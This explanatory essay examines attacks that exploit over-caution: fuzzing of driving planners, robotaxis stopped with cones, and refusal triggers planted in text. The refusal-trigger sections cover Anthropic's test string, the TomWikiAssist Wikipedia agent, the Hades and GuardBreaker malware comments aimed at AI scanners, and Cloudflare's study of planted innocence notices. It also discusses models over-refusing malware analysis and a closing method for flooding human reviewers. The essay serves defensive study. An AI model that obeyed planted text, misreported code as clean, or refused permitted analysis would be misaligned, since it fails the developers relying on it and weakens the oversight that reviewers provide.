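In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues were the first to search systematically for ways to exploit over-cautious driving planners. They looked for cases where an attacker could turn a normal driving decision into an over-cautious one, so that the car fails to complete its journey or takes much longer. Such decisions include emergency stops, permanent stops and giving up a necessary turn or lane change.

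The attacker may only add ordinary things that follow the rules of the road, such as a parked bicycle, a pedestrian on the pavement or another car. Objects in the car's path are excluded because stopping for them is correct. The study therefore covers only false fallbacks, not blockades in which protesters put cones in front of a car.

To search automatically, the researchers needed a way to tell whether a stop was needless, so they wrote rules called planning invariants. Each has a driving situation, limits on where nearby objects may be, and the action the car should still take. For example, a car following a lane should keep driving when all the stationary objects are outside the lane boundaries, so the software is flawed if any arrangement of such objects makes the car stop. The rules cover eight situations and come from common driving norms, including those in a driver's handbook.

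The search tool, PlanFuzz, starts from a recorded moment in a simulated drive. It adds objects at random, moves any that break the limits to a permitted place, and runs the planner. It keeps the most promising arrangements, alters them slightly and runs the planner again.

The planner's decision usually stays the same until the car suddenly stops, so it is a poor guide to which arrangements are close to causing a stop. PlanFuzz therefore examines the comparisons in the code that lead to the decision. If the planner stops when the free space is under 2.11 metres, an arrangement that leaves 2.2 metres is more promising than one that leaves 2.6.

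Wan and colleagues used PlanFuzz to test Baidu's Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and one version of Autoware, with 28,789 starting points from 40 simulated drives. PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware.

| Driving situation | System | Harmless presence | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
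| Following a lane | Autoware | Vehicles in other lanes | Emergency stop |
| Changing lanes | Apollo | Vehicle behind the car | Gives up the lane change |
| Going round a blockage | Apollo | Vehicle or object beyond the blockage | Permanent stop |
| Going round a blockage | Apollo | Object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | Person standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | Person walking away from the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
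| Stop sign | Apollo | Parked bicycles | Permanent stop |

PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to find each flaw, while a general-purpose testing tool found none of them in 24 hours. The comparison favoured PlanFuzz by using starting points from which it had already succeeded, but that alone cannot explain such a large gap.

### From a safety margin to a permanent stop

The first flaw in the table comes from the 0.4-metre safety margin that Apollo 5.0 keeps from any stationary object. Suppose the car is on a single-lane road 2.7 metres wide, the minimum for an urban lane, with a box just outside the lane on each side.

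1. The planner starts with the full width of the lane, 2.7 metres.
2. It subtracts 0.4 metres on each side to keep clear of the boxes, which leaves 1.9 metres.
3. It compares this with the width of the car, which is 2.11 metres including the mirrors, and concludes that the lane is blocked.
4. There is no other lane to use, so the car stops.
5. The boxes don't move, so the planner keeps reaching the same conclusion, and the car stays where it is.

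The lane is empty throughout. A car driving down the middle would have about 30 centimetres to spare on each side, which may be too little at 50 kilometres an hour but should be enough at walking pace. A single box would not stop the car, because 2.3 metres would remain.

Autoware has a similar flaw with a much larger margin of 1.2 metres. Two objects can therefore block a lane up to 4.35 metres wide, which includes the lanes on most ordinary roads. They can block a 2.7-metre lane even when both are more than 80 centimetres outside it.

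### What the demonstrations showed

Wan and colleagues tested three of the flaws in a simulator with the complete driving software, including the parts that detect objects and control the car. In the first test, a car running Autoware stopped about 10 metres short of two cardboard boxes beside an empty lane. It was still there after about 30 minutes, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never move.

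In the second, bicycles parked beside a junction stopped a car running Apollo at a stop sign. Apollo lets vehicles that arrived earlier go first, and it treated any bicycle within 5 metres of the centre of a lane as waiting to go. The parked bicycles never moved, so the car waited indefinitely. Apollo has time limits meant to prevent endless waiting, but two bicycles were enough to make them fail.

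In the third case, Apollo gave up a lane change because of a car following close behind. It treated any vehicle within 2.5 metres of the centre of the target lane as being in that lane. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a car 2.11 metres wide in the middle of the adjacent lane has its near side 2.45 metres from that centre. An ordinary driver who follows too closely could therefore trigger the flaw without knowing it.

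The researchers also tested the Autoware flaw with a real car. They put a box and a rubbish bin beside a 3.5-metre lane marked out in a car park, and a person drove the car along the lane for safety. When they ran Autoware's detection and planning software on the recorded data, it detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. The flaw therefore doesn't depend on the simulator's tidy data, although the software never stopped a real car.

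### Flaws in newer versions

Apollo's and Autoware's planners may be very different from those in commercial robotaxis, whose code isn't public. Wan and colleagues cite videos of Waymo cars that got stuck, including one that stopped for more than 10 minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. The car called remote staff twice, which made things worse, and a road crew eventually had to come. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspect the planner was at fault, but they couldn't confirm the cause.

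The flaws in Apollo 5.0 were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time. It's unclear whether Baidu has fixed them since. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested version 7.0, but their simulations added only one moving vehicle and no roadside boxes or bicycles, so they couldn't have triggered most of the earlier flaws.

The researchers found new ways for Apollo to get stuck without an adversary. In 20,635 tests, they recorded 520 hazardous behaviours and sorted them into 15 categories. Five categories, with 156 cases in total, consisted entirely of cars that stopped and didn't move again. Three more mixed such cases with collisions or failed journeys.

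At a stop sign, Apollo's planner places an imaginary wall in front of the car and removes it when the car may go, but only while the planner is in its stop-sign mode. If the car recalculated its route just after its front crossed the line, the planner switched to its ordinary driving mode and never removed the wall. In another case, the car stayed behind a stopped vehicle near a junction, where Apollo forbids lane changes. Apollo's documentation describes a way out after a long wait, but the code doesn't include it. The car was right to stop but should not have stayed there forever, and an adversary could exploit this with one parked car.

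Kim and colleagues fixed four of the 15 categories in their own copy of Apollo and saw no side effects in further tests. One fix dealt with a car that couldn't change lanes because the lane centres were 3.88 metres apart and the limit was 3.8. Other categories would need new features or changes that might cause failures elsewhere.

The same planner was also sometimes not cautious enough. It hit a stationary vehicle in two cases, and the researchers traced one of these collisions to software that prioritized a comfortable ride over hard braking. Making the planner less cautious everywhere therefore wouldn't fix it.

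There is less evidence on newer versions of Autoware. *FuzzSense* (2025) added false lidar objects to a simulation of Autoware.Universe. An object about 30 metres away and outside the lane caused no unsafe change in the car's behaviour, while one close ahead in its path made it stop completely. This small demonstration didn't test objects on both sides of a narrow lane. A car can also be stationary because of a software fault rather than caution. *Txt2Sce* (2025) found that Autoware sometimes failed to start even when it had a valid path, because parts of the software started in the wrong order.

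### Learned planners

Many newer planners learn to drive from examples instead of following written rules. They may have no fixed margin for an attacker to exploit, but they could have similar weaknesses that are harder to find because there are no written rules to inspect.

Researchers have mostly tested these planners for collisions. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports 291 new collisions in two learned systems. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) found that two other learned systems completed fewer journeys when surrounding traffic behaved aggressively, but the lower completion rate could reflect either crashes or needless stops.

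Attacks on learned planners have mostly aimed to cause unsafe driving. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacked planners that score a fixed set of possible paths and follow the highest-scoring one. The scores are often close, so small changes to the input can make the planner pick a dangerous path. If the set includes stopping, an attacker could presumably make the planner stop instead, but the paper's attacks aimed for unsafe driving.

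Some learned planners also have rules that can only make the car more cautious. In *Commit2Drive* (2026), rules can forbid the car to keep its speed or accelerate, for example near a red light, but they never forbid it to slow down or stop. This is sensible protection against collisions, but it does not prevent a false fallback.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes training scenes in which a stop sign applies to the car and others in which it applies only to the cross street, where the car should continue without braking. Similar pairs of scenes could teach a planner to ignore roadside boxes and parked bicycles, though an attacker could look for harmless objects that the training left out.

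### Why a smaller margin is hard to justify

Wan and colleagues attribute one of the nine flaws they found to a probable programming bug and the other eight to over-cautious settings or logic. They warn that reducing the margins could compromise safety, because developers may already have tuned them to prevent collisions.

PlanFuzz's tests can't show how much margin a car needs, because they give the planner the exact position of every object, so a margin that allows for sensor errors seems to have no benefit. Suppose that on a real road the error in measuring the edge of a box is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The chance that the box is at least 40 centimetres closer than it appears is about 1 in 32,000. For 30 centimetres it is about 1 in 740, so cutting the margin from 40 to 30 centimetres makes an error that exceeds it about 43 times as likely.

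A developer would also need a lot of evidence that a smaller margin is safe. Showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one pass in a million ends in a collision would take about three million passes without one. A simulator can run that many, but the result is only as reliable as its model of sensor errors.

Wan and colleagues suggest varying the margin with speed, since a slower car needs less room. In the example with two boxes, the car might creep through the gap instead of stopping. The planner would also have to account for the car's size and road conditions. Wan and colleagues leave the design to future work.

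A car also can't tell whether somebody left an object by accident or on purpose. Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, told Bell, who wrote about the study for the University of California, that objects left either way "can cause erratic driving behavior". The car should drive past a box beside an empty lane in either case. Intent matters more to the operator, who may need to decide whether to call the police or just have someone clear the road.

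Wan and colleagues also propose detecting suspicious arrangements of roadside objects. Detection could help an operator investigate, but letting the car drive less cautiously in response would be risky. Rubbish can fall into a suspicious pattern by chance, and an attacker who wanted a collision could arrange objects that way deliberately.

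## Street incidents in which people immobilised driverless taxis

People on the street have stopped driverless taxis with traffic cones, their own cars and their own bodies. They did this without a search program like the one Wan and colleagues used to find harmless objects that would stop a driverless car.

Some people attacked driverless taxis before they knew how to stop them. In Arizona in 2020, one man followed Waymo's vans all day to throw eggs at them, according to The Truth About Cars' *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (2021). A Jeep driver had earlier deliberately bullied the vans off the road. Later attacks were easier because people could make the cars stand still.

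### Cones on hoods in San Francisco

Safe Street Rebel campaigns for cycling, walking and public transport. It timed its "Week of Cone" in July 2023 to precede a California Public Utilities Commission vote on whether Waymo and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, could expand across San Francisco and charge fares. The group argued that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and were "a surveillance nightmare", as Taylor reported. In Fox LA's *Activists disable SF autonomous vehicles by placing traffic cones on hoods*, a member said that residents had never agreed to be "human guinea pigs".

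Mission Local (2023) sent a reporter with four members on the night of 8 July. They met at about 9:30, saw about eight self-driving cars in 45 minutes, and had stopped three by the time they gave up at 11. One attempt failed because dark windows hid a passenger. On their best night that week they stopped about ten cars. They sometimes stopped the same Cruise car twice.

The direct loss to the companies was probably small. Company crews could reach a car in as little as ten minutes. If each of the three cars waited 20 minutes, it took four people a combined six hours to remove one hour of taxi service. The two companies had around 400 cars out at night, judging by the fleet sizes in KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), so even ten stops affected at most 2.5 percent of them. Cruise told Taylor that the protest had little impact on its fleet. The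 protesters gained far more in publicity. One of their posts had some 4.6 million views, and about 35 media outlets asked for interviews.

A car could physically drive off with a cone on its hood, because the cone doesn't obstruct the wheels. Mission Local attributes the stop to software that treats cones as signs of an emergency. Waymo's spokesperson called the protesters' understanding of its cars incorrect, and neither company answered KQED's questions about why a cone disables the cars. Stopping is reasonable if the cone covers a sensor, because the car has lost part of its view, but it is a false fallback if the software has only recognised a cone.

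In both cases, a human driver would get out, lift the cone off and drive away within a minute. The protesters chose empty cars to spare passengers, but this also meant nobody was aboard to remove the cone.

A San Francisco resident later used this difference to keep Waymos out of a dead-end street. Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours* describes a cone with a sign asking human drivers to move the cones, drive in and put them back. Complaints to the city's service line had apparently not helped. Following the sign takes a human driver a few seconds, but a driverless car cannot do it.

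The harm to other people is harder to estimate. San Francisco's transport agency said it didn't endorse anything that might put more disabled driverless cars on the streets, because they interfered with emergency response and transit. Police and fire officials had already counted 55 incidents in six months in which the cars got in the way of rescue operations. The protesters were adding to a problem they complained about, although they had a rule against stopping cars at bus stops or in the middle of junctions.

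### Fifty orders to one street

In July 2025, the software engineer Riley Walz gathered 50 people at dusk near a long dead-end street in San Francisco, where they all ordered a Waymo at once and nobody got in. According to Walz, quoted in *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025), the cars left after about ten minutes and Waymo charged a $5 no-show fee. The company eventually disabled all rides within two blocks until the morning.

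The fees came to $250. If all 50 cars came and each waited ten minutes, the prank used up a little over eight hours of taxi time, and the participants paid Waymo about $30 for each hour. The prank probably did more harm to neighbours who wanted a ride that night than to Waymo.

The cars' caution played little part in this, because waiting for a customer is ordinary behaviour. The fallback that disrupted service was Waymo's decision to close the area. Much of the closure was probably unnecessary, since the pranksters had no reason to stay all night, but the company couldn't be sure they wouldn't order again.

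Fifty human taxi drivers might also have turned up, but the later ones would have seen the queue, and some would have phoned the customer or cancelled. Walz reported that three or four human drivers who came along laughed and drove round the Waymos. Driverless cars can also crowd into a street without any prank, as dozens did in a San Francisco cul-de-sac, according to KQED.

Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, uses the prank to argue for stronger cybersecurity rules. California already requires companies to show that they can monitor, update and maintain their fleets safely. But the prank involved no break-in, and each order was a valid customer request, so a check on individual orders would have approved all 50. To catch the prank, Waymo would have needed to limit how many cars it sends to one street, which would also affect people leaving a concert.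 Walz made the same comparison and said that Waymo had handled the prank well. SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street In Prankster's DDoS Attack* (2025) doubted that many others would go to the trouble, and finding 50 willing people seems to be the main obstacle.

### Passengers in a halted car

The protesters and pranksters avoided trapping anyone. In January 2026, a man enraged by robots harassed passengers in a Waymo that did not drive them away. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* uses the attack to argue that the absence of a human driver matters socially as well as mechanically. On 9 May 2026, vandals smashed another Waymo with a rider trapped inside. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists Waymo's remote assistance and fleet management among the systems allegedly implicated.

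Part of the problem is simply that the attacker is blocking the car, since a human driver wouldn't run over someone standing in front of it either. But a frightened driver could reverse, steer around the attacker or pull away as soon as there was a gap. If a driverless car stays put whenever somebody is close to it, the attacker decides how long the stop lasts. The passenger can end it only by getting out, which may be the most dangerous option.

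Letting an occupied car move while people are near is a risky general remedy. Suppose one in 10,000 cases of someone standing close to a stopped taxi is an attack. A car that always moved off would do so 9,999 times near people who meant no harm, including children and people who had been drinking. Moving only when the passenger reports an attack would avoid most of that risk, but a false report could make the car drive close to people. The operator would therefore want staff to check the cameras first, and the passenger would have to wait for an answer.

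People can also block a car by refusing to move. In Austin, a group obstructed a Waymo until police made them leave, according to Motor1. Less cautious software would not have solved the problem, because the people really were in the way.

### Cones and eggs in Denver

Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026. San Vicente (2026) reports in *Un mystérieux conducteur de Lyft harcèle les robotaxis Waymo* that by late November the company had counted at least 30 egg attacks on its cars and attributed all of them to one man. The man pulls his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, takes cones from the boot and places them around the Waymo. He then throws the eggs, sometimes without leaving his seat.

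A human driver would also have stopped behind the Corolla. The cones immobilise the car because it is cautious, whereas a human driver could reverse over them or get out and move them. A human driver could also confront the man, which might discourage him from throwing anything. Three years after the Week of Cone, cones could still immobilise a Waymo. Waymo can't program its cars to ignore cones, because road workers use them to mark real dangers, some of which a car's sensors may not detect.

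The widely reported cost of about $2,000 appears to be for cleaning. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) reproduces a news report that Waymo had told the police about seven of the incidents, and adds that the company temporarily withdrew the egged cars and spent about $2,000 cleaning them. Tangermann gives roughly the same sum as the total cost of "the incidents", right after mentioning seven eggings in October. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, says "up to $2,000". None of these accounts makes clear whether the sum covers the seven incidents or all 30, so the average cleaning cost could be about $286 or $67 per incident.

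The table combines these figures with rough guesses that a car out of service loses $25 an hour in fares, that each incident costs the man $15 in eggs, fuel and half an hour of his time, and that a pair of cones costs $30.

| Per incident | Low estimate of leverage | High estimate of leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | $67 | $286 |
| Lost fares | $50 (two hours) | $200 (eight hours) |
| **Waymo's loss** | **$117** | **$486** |
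| Eggs, fuel and time | $15 | $15 |
| Cones | $30 (left behind) | $0 (reused) |
| **The man's cost** | **$45** | **$15** |
| **Leverage** | **2.6** | **32** |

Even the high estimate is below the leverage of 50 in the earlier taxi example, mainly because that example assumed a trigger cost only $1, while this man has to drive around looking for cars. The table leaves out the time that Waymo's investigator and the police spent on the case, which may have cost more than the cleaning.

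Most of Waymo's loss comes from the eggs. Trapping a car for ten minutes would cost the company only about $4 in fares, less than the value of the man's own time. In this case, the car's caution hurts Waymo mainly by making the car an easy target to throw eggs at.

### How many incidents go unrecorded

People have immobilised driverless taxis with cheap equipment and no technical skill. These cases don't show how often this happens, because most became public through someone who wanted attention or made a complaint. Walz's prank took place in July, but most people learned of it in October, when he posted about it.

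Denver has the best count of these incidents because Waymo's cars carry cameras and the company kept its own tally. Waymo included only seven of the 30 incidents in its complaint to the police, so an estimate based on that complaint would have been about a quarter of the company's count. The count also includes eggings, and it might omit a driver who blocked a car for a minute and left.

The 30 incidents should be compared with the miles Waymo's cars drive in Denver, an unpublished number much smaller than the total for all its cities. Stumpf reports that total as about four million miles a week, which makes the incidents look very rare. One man may be responsible for all 30, so the rate could fall to almost nothing if he stopped, or multiply if a few people imitated him.

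Failed attempts are even harder to count, because an attacker who fails to stop a car has nothing to film and the company may never notice. Mission Local's reporter saw three cars stopped and one attempt fail, too few cases to establish a success rate.

### Legal and official responses

San Francisco's protesters stayed anonymous because they weren't sure that putting cones on the cars was legal. Waymo called it vandalism and said it would notify the police. The police hadn't told Mission Local whether it was a crime. One reader of the article pointed to sections of California's vehicle code on tampering with vehicles and interfering with a driver's control. A cone resting on a hood may not count as tampering, and an empty driverless car has no driver to interfere with. The state's motor vehicle department told Fox LA that it was aware of the incidents.

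The protest did not achieve its immediate political aim. The commission postponed its vote from 13 July to 10 August, according to Government Technology's *Why are people putting traffic cones on self-driving cars in San Francisco?* In August it voted 3–1 to let both companies carry passengers at all hours.

In Denver, the district attorney's office declined to bring charges. A spokesman told the *Denver Post*, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed". Waymo disagrees, since it had to clean the cars and take them off the road. The prosecutors' reasoning depends on the eggs leaving no lasting mark and ignores the time the cars spent trapped. If other prosecutors took the same view, someone who only stopped cars would face less legal risk than someone who scratched one.

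The office is collecting evidence of possible damage and working with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the man. As of 3 December, officials were still investigating whether he had committed a crime. The police have photographs and video of him, and the Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers, but nobody has publicly identified him.

A civil claim for the cleaning bill would recover about $2,000, which might not cover a lawyer's fees, so a court order to stay away from the cars would probably be more useful to Waymo. A fine could also discourage the man. A 50 percent chance of a single $1,000 fine over the 30 incidents would have added about $17 to his expected cost for each one, roughly doubling what he spends when he reuses his cones.

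## Refusal triggers planted in code and web pages

Until about May 2026, there was a fixed string of characters that made Claude models stop. Anthropic, which develops the models, had published the string for developers to use.

### The test string

Anthropic runs classifiers that check a Claude model's answer as it reaches the user and can cut it off partway. Anthropic's guidance from September 2025 warned developers that their application would then get a refusal code but no message to show the user. Software that isn't ready for this might display half an answer and hang. The security writer Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the magic string let developers test this case reliably without writing a request that broke Anthropic's rules.

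The string itself was harmless, so every refusal it caused in real use was a false fallback. An attacker could plant it in any text that a Claude model would later read. Frichette's examples include support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and chats that several people share.

One exposure could also block the rest of a conversation, because a language model keeps no memory between calls and the application resends the whole conversation with each new message. If the third message loads a web page containing the string, the application sends that page again with the fourth, and the model refuses again, even if the user has changed the subject. Anthropic's guidance told developers that refusals would continue until they removed the turn that caused them. A program that replayed its history automatically could therefore stay blocked until somebody found and deleted the string.

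Frichette regards this as a risk in how developers build applications, not a vulnerability in Claude, which seems a little generous to Anthropic. A careful developer could filter out the string, but Anthropic had given everyone a trigger that worked on applications without that filter.

### Keeping AI readers out

Some people used the string to protect their own property. The blogger Aphyr, who had been getting a lot of spam written by language models, added it to every page of a personal site. In Aphyr's tests, Claude ignored the string in most parts of a web page and stopped only when the string had one particular kind of formatting. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current version, so the string took a while to work.

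After that, asking Claude about the site paused the chat with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. A site owner can reasonably object to AI systems reading their pages, but the pause interrupted the person who had asked the question, and the notice gave them a misleading reason for it.

### Stopping an agent through its talk page

In March 2026, an AI agent built on Claude began writing Wikipedia articles under the name TomWikiAssist. Volunteers identified the writing as AI-generated on 6 March, and the agent confirmed it. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an editor then posted the string on the account's talk page, where editors leave messages for one another, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account.

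*The Refusal String Attack*, a post on TomWikiAssist's blog, describes the effect on the operator's side. The agent's scheduled program fetched the talk page on each run, and each time the session ended without an error message. The only clue was a log entry about violations of Anthropic's usage policy. This pointed to something the agent was doing, so the first attempted fix was to remove its Wikipedia task. The sessions kept failing, apparently because the string was still in the context saved from earlier runs.

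Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then changed the software to replace the string before the model could read it, and cleared the saved context. If posting the string took the editor a minute and a person did all the debugging, the operator spent about 700 times as long on the incident as the editor did.

An agent's blog is a weak source, but other evidence supports this account. The Wikipedian reports that an editor posted the string again within about a week and the agent carried on. That editor searched the public record of the agent's code and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. TomWikiAssist's *The Interrogation*, dated 12 March, also describes the string as having no effect, which is consistent with the repair having been made by then.

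This is the clearest case of a planted refusal trigger stopping a working system. The harm was small, and Wikipedia's editors would probably not call it harm, since the agent was breaking their rules. The string gave little protection against a prepared operator, because its text never varied and a simple filter was enough to remove it.

### Withdrawal

Frichette reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had patched the behaviour so that the string no longer caused a refusal. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* no longer includes a test string. Refusals now come with a category and an explanation, information that might have saved TomWikiAssist's operator some of those twelve hours.

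The classifiers remain, and refusals still continue until the developer resets the conversation. A refusal also still reaches the application as a successful response. Anthropic warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss it, and that a refused request in a large batch comes back marked as succeeded. Anyone who can write text that triggers a classifier can therefore still cause a silent failure. Such text is harder to filter than a fixed string because it can be worded in many ways.

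### Hades

Malware authors were using text of this kind by June 2026. The "Hades" campaign spread through PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, as part of a larger series of attacks that had also hit npm, its JavaScript counterpart. The malware steals passwords and access keys from developers' computers and the servers that build their software. The first Hades wave consisted of 37 malicious files in 19 packages, according to The Hacker News (2026).

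The security company Socket found 23 more, and its count for the larger wave reached 471 files. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a long comment at the top of the main malicious file. The comment doesn't affect the malware, because computers skip comments when they run a program. It contains fake system instructions and text meant to trigger a model's safety rules, which SC Media describes as requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons. A model that refuses at this point never reports on the malicious code further down.

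Another security firm, StepSecurity, interprets the text instead as an instruction to ignore the code and report the package as clean. The comment may be meant to do both, since Socket also mentions fake instructions, but the two aims conflict because a model that refuses can't write the clean report.

Socket says the comment can cause refusals in weak pipelines, but none of these firms describes a scanner that let a package through because of it. Hades was a real attack on packages, but so far the refusal text is evidence only of an attempt to trigger refusals. Other detection methods caught at least part of the campaign quickly. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that attackers published six packages in under a minute on 8 June and that the company quarantined all six within half an hour. The attackers uploaded them with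 a JavaScript tool, which is unusual for Python packages.

Socket's AI scanner also recognised one of the later packages as malicious. That package contained only a loader, not the file with the comment, so the detection is not evidence of whether the comment affects the scanner.

### Why a refusal can let malware through

If a build system blocks only the packages that the model calls malicious, it will install a package that the model refuses to assess. Installing only the packages that the model calls clean prevents this, but an attacker can then block a harmless package by getting weapons-related text into it.

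Some systems also let the model decide which checks to run. Olejnik points out in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that if such a model stops at the start, no later checks run and no evidence is collected. The record can look like a normal completion. He recommends marking these cases "assessment incomplete" and retrying them without a language model.

To test whether current products refuse, JFrog researchers gave several models a malicious npm package from the same wider campaign. The package opened with text about weapon systems.

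| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every set-up tried | Refused |
| Gemini, through its programming interface | Refused |
| Gemini, in its chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Identified the malware and the planted text |

When a request failed, the model had often begun to describe the suspicious code correctly before a separate safety filter replaced its answer with a refusal. JFrog concludes that the outcome depended on whether a filter was in place, not on how capable the model was.

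The test covers a single file, and JFrog doesn't report how many times it ran each set-up, so the results can't give a refusal rate. They do show that ordinary products from two large developers refused a real malware sample. The test didn't address whether anyone's pipeline then accepted the file.

### GuardBreaker

At the end of August 2026, Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reported the same trick in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The security company ESET had found a script from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually targets transport and energy companies. The script downloads further malware and includes a request for help with a nuclear weapon in one of its comments. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

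ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group expected an AI system among the target's defences. The group had also checked for conventional analysis tools in other recent attacks, which supports that reading. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so the group may have thought it worth a try. ESET published no test of whether any model refuses the script and doesn't say that the comment helped the attack, so GuardBreaker is evidence only of the group's intent.

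### What Cloudflare measured

The largest experiment on planted text in code tested notices claiming that the code was legitimate, rather than refusal triggers. In March 2026, the internet company Cloudflare found a script on its servers with thousands of lines of such notices, addressed to AI reviewers. Cloudflare (2026) then inserted similar notices into 100 scripts it already knew to be malicious or abusive and asked seven unnamed models to judge them. It made 18,400 calls to the models, with 1 to 1,000 notices per script.

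These notices were meant to cause a wrong verdict, so most of the results concern integrity attacks. Twenty notices cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90 to 67 percent. Changes in the other six models' rates ranged from a 5-point drop to a 10-point rise, and with only 100 scripts per model, some of those changes could be chance. At 1,000 notices, five of the seven models flagged more scripts than they had with none, apparently because the repeated claims of innocence looked suspicious.

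Cloudflare emphasises that detection fell from 67.3 to 53.3 percent when the notices made up less than 1 percent of a script. That comparison is misleading because notices take up such a small share mainly in very large scripts, most of which the models missed anyway. The table shows the detection rates for scripts of similar size.

| Size of script | Number of scripts | No notices | 1 notice | 20 notices |
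|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Burying the code in a large file gained the attacker about 80 percentage points, and adding the notices gained about 5 more.

In Cloudflare's study, two of the three most advanced models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict at 1,000 notices. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it calculated detection by the share of notices in a script, so its figure of 99 percent for scripts that were more than half notices covers only the calls that produced a usable answer. The study does not report how many calls failed to produce one, and a pipeline that waits for the word "malicious" would do nothing in those cases.

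### Does caution create the blind spot?

JFrog argues that developers who spend a year making a model more cautious may have given attackers "a more reliable off switch". Its own test partly supports this, since the filters prevented the analysis, but it doesn't show that caution in general is to blame. ChatGPT's developer also trains its models to refuse help with weapons, yet ChatGPT read the file to the end. The laboratory attacks on question-answering systems also revealed large differences between models that all refuse dangerous requests. A filter that reacts to a topic wherever it appears seems more of a problem here than a model that declines to help build a weapon.

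JFrog recommends putting the file inside a clearly marked block and telling the model that everything in it is material to analyse. This should help keep the model from obeying the planted text. It would probably help less against a filter, because JFrog also found that the filter evaluates the whole input at once.

Cloudflare advises deleting comments before the model reads the code. That would have removed the planted text from both Hades and GuardBreaker, but an attacker can put the text elsewhere. Koi describes an earlier npm package that stored a message to AI reviewers in an unused variable, which deleting comments would not remove. In that case, though, the message itself set off Koi's detector.

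The best-supported reply is that conventional detection still works. Socket makes this point about Hades, and JFrog lists signs in its own sample that could be detected without a model, such as a package of type definitions that ran a program during installation. A company that uses a language model as one check among several loses little when the model refuses. The risk is greatest for companies that have replaced their other checks with a model.

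ESET, JFrog and Olejnik all advise checking further when a scanner gives no answer. A refusal is stronger evidence of malice if the scanner rarely refuses harmless files. Suppose one package in 1,000 is malicious, a tenth of the malicious ones carry text that always causes a refusal, and the scanner otherwise refuses one package in 1,000. About 9 percent of refused packages are then malicious, roughly 90 times the share among all packages. But if the scanner refuses 10 percent of packages without that text, only 0.19 percent of refused packages are malicious, less than twice the share among all packages.

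That second case is plausible because the models tested in *Defensive Refusal Bias* refused about a third of malware-analysis requests. A scanner like that would send thousands of harmless packages for review, and the few harmful ones would be hard to find among them. As with phantom braking, fewer accidental refusals would make deliberate ones easier to notice.

A second model could take some of this work. ESET recommends using several, and in JFrog's test a model from another developer would have caught the file that Claude's filter blocked. Anthropic's advice to retry on a different Claude model looks less promising because every Claude set-up JFrog tried refused the file. Files that the other models also refuse have to go to an isolated test machine or a person. An attacker can add to that workload by publishing harmless packages containing the same kind of text.

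## Evidence on flooding the people who review an AI system's requests

A system that asks a person when it is unsure can work only as fast as that person answers. An attacker who can't make the system stop directly may therefore be able to stop it by sending its reviewers more requests than they can handle.

### How a queue fails

Suppose a reviewer takes a minute on average to review a request, and so can handle 60 an hour. If *a* requests arrive each hour, the average time from sending a request to getting an answer is 1/(60 − *a*) hours.

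| Requests per hour | Mean time to an answer | Requests unanswered at a typical moment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 45 | 4 minutes | 3 |
| 57 | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 59 | 1 hour | 59 |
| 60 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A queue forms even when the reviewer has time to spare, because requests sometimes come in bunches and the reviewer can't save idle time for later. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, and that most take under a minute to review while a few take much longer. It also assumes that the reviewer takes them in order and never tires, that nobody gives up waiting, and that the load has been steady for some time.

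Extra requests cause the most delay when the reviewer is already near capacity. Twelve more requests an hour lengthen the mean wait by 80 seconds if the reviewer was getting 30 an hour, and by 16 minutes if the reviewer was getting 45. An attacker who sends them on a busy evening therefore adds twelve times as much delay.

The damage also lasts longer than the flood. If 90 requests arrive in one hour, about 30 are left over at the end. When the load falls back to 45 an hour, the reviewer reduces the backlog by only 15 an hour and needs two more hours to clear it.

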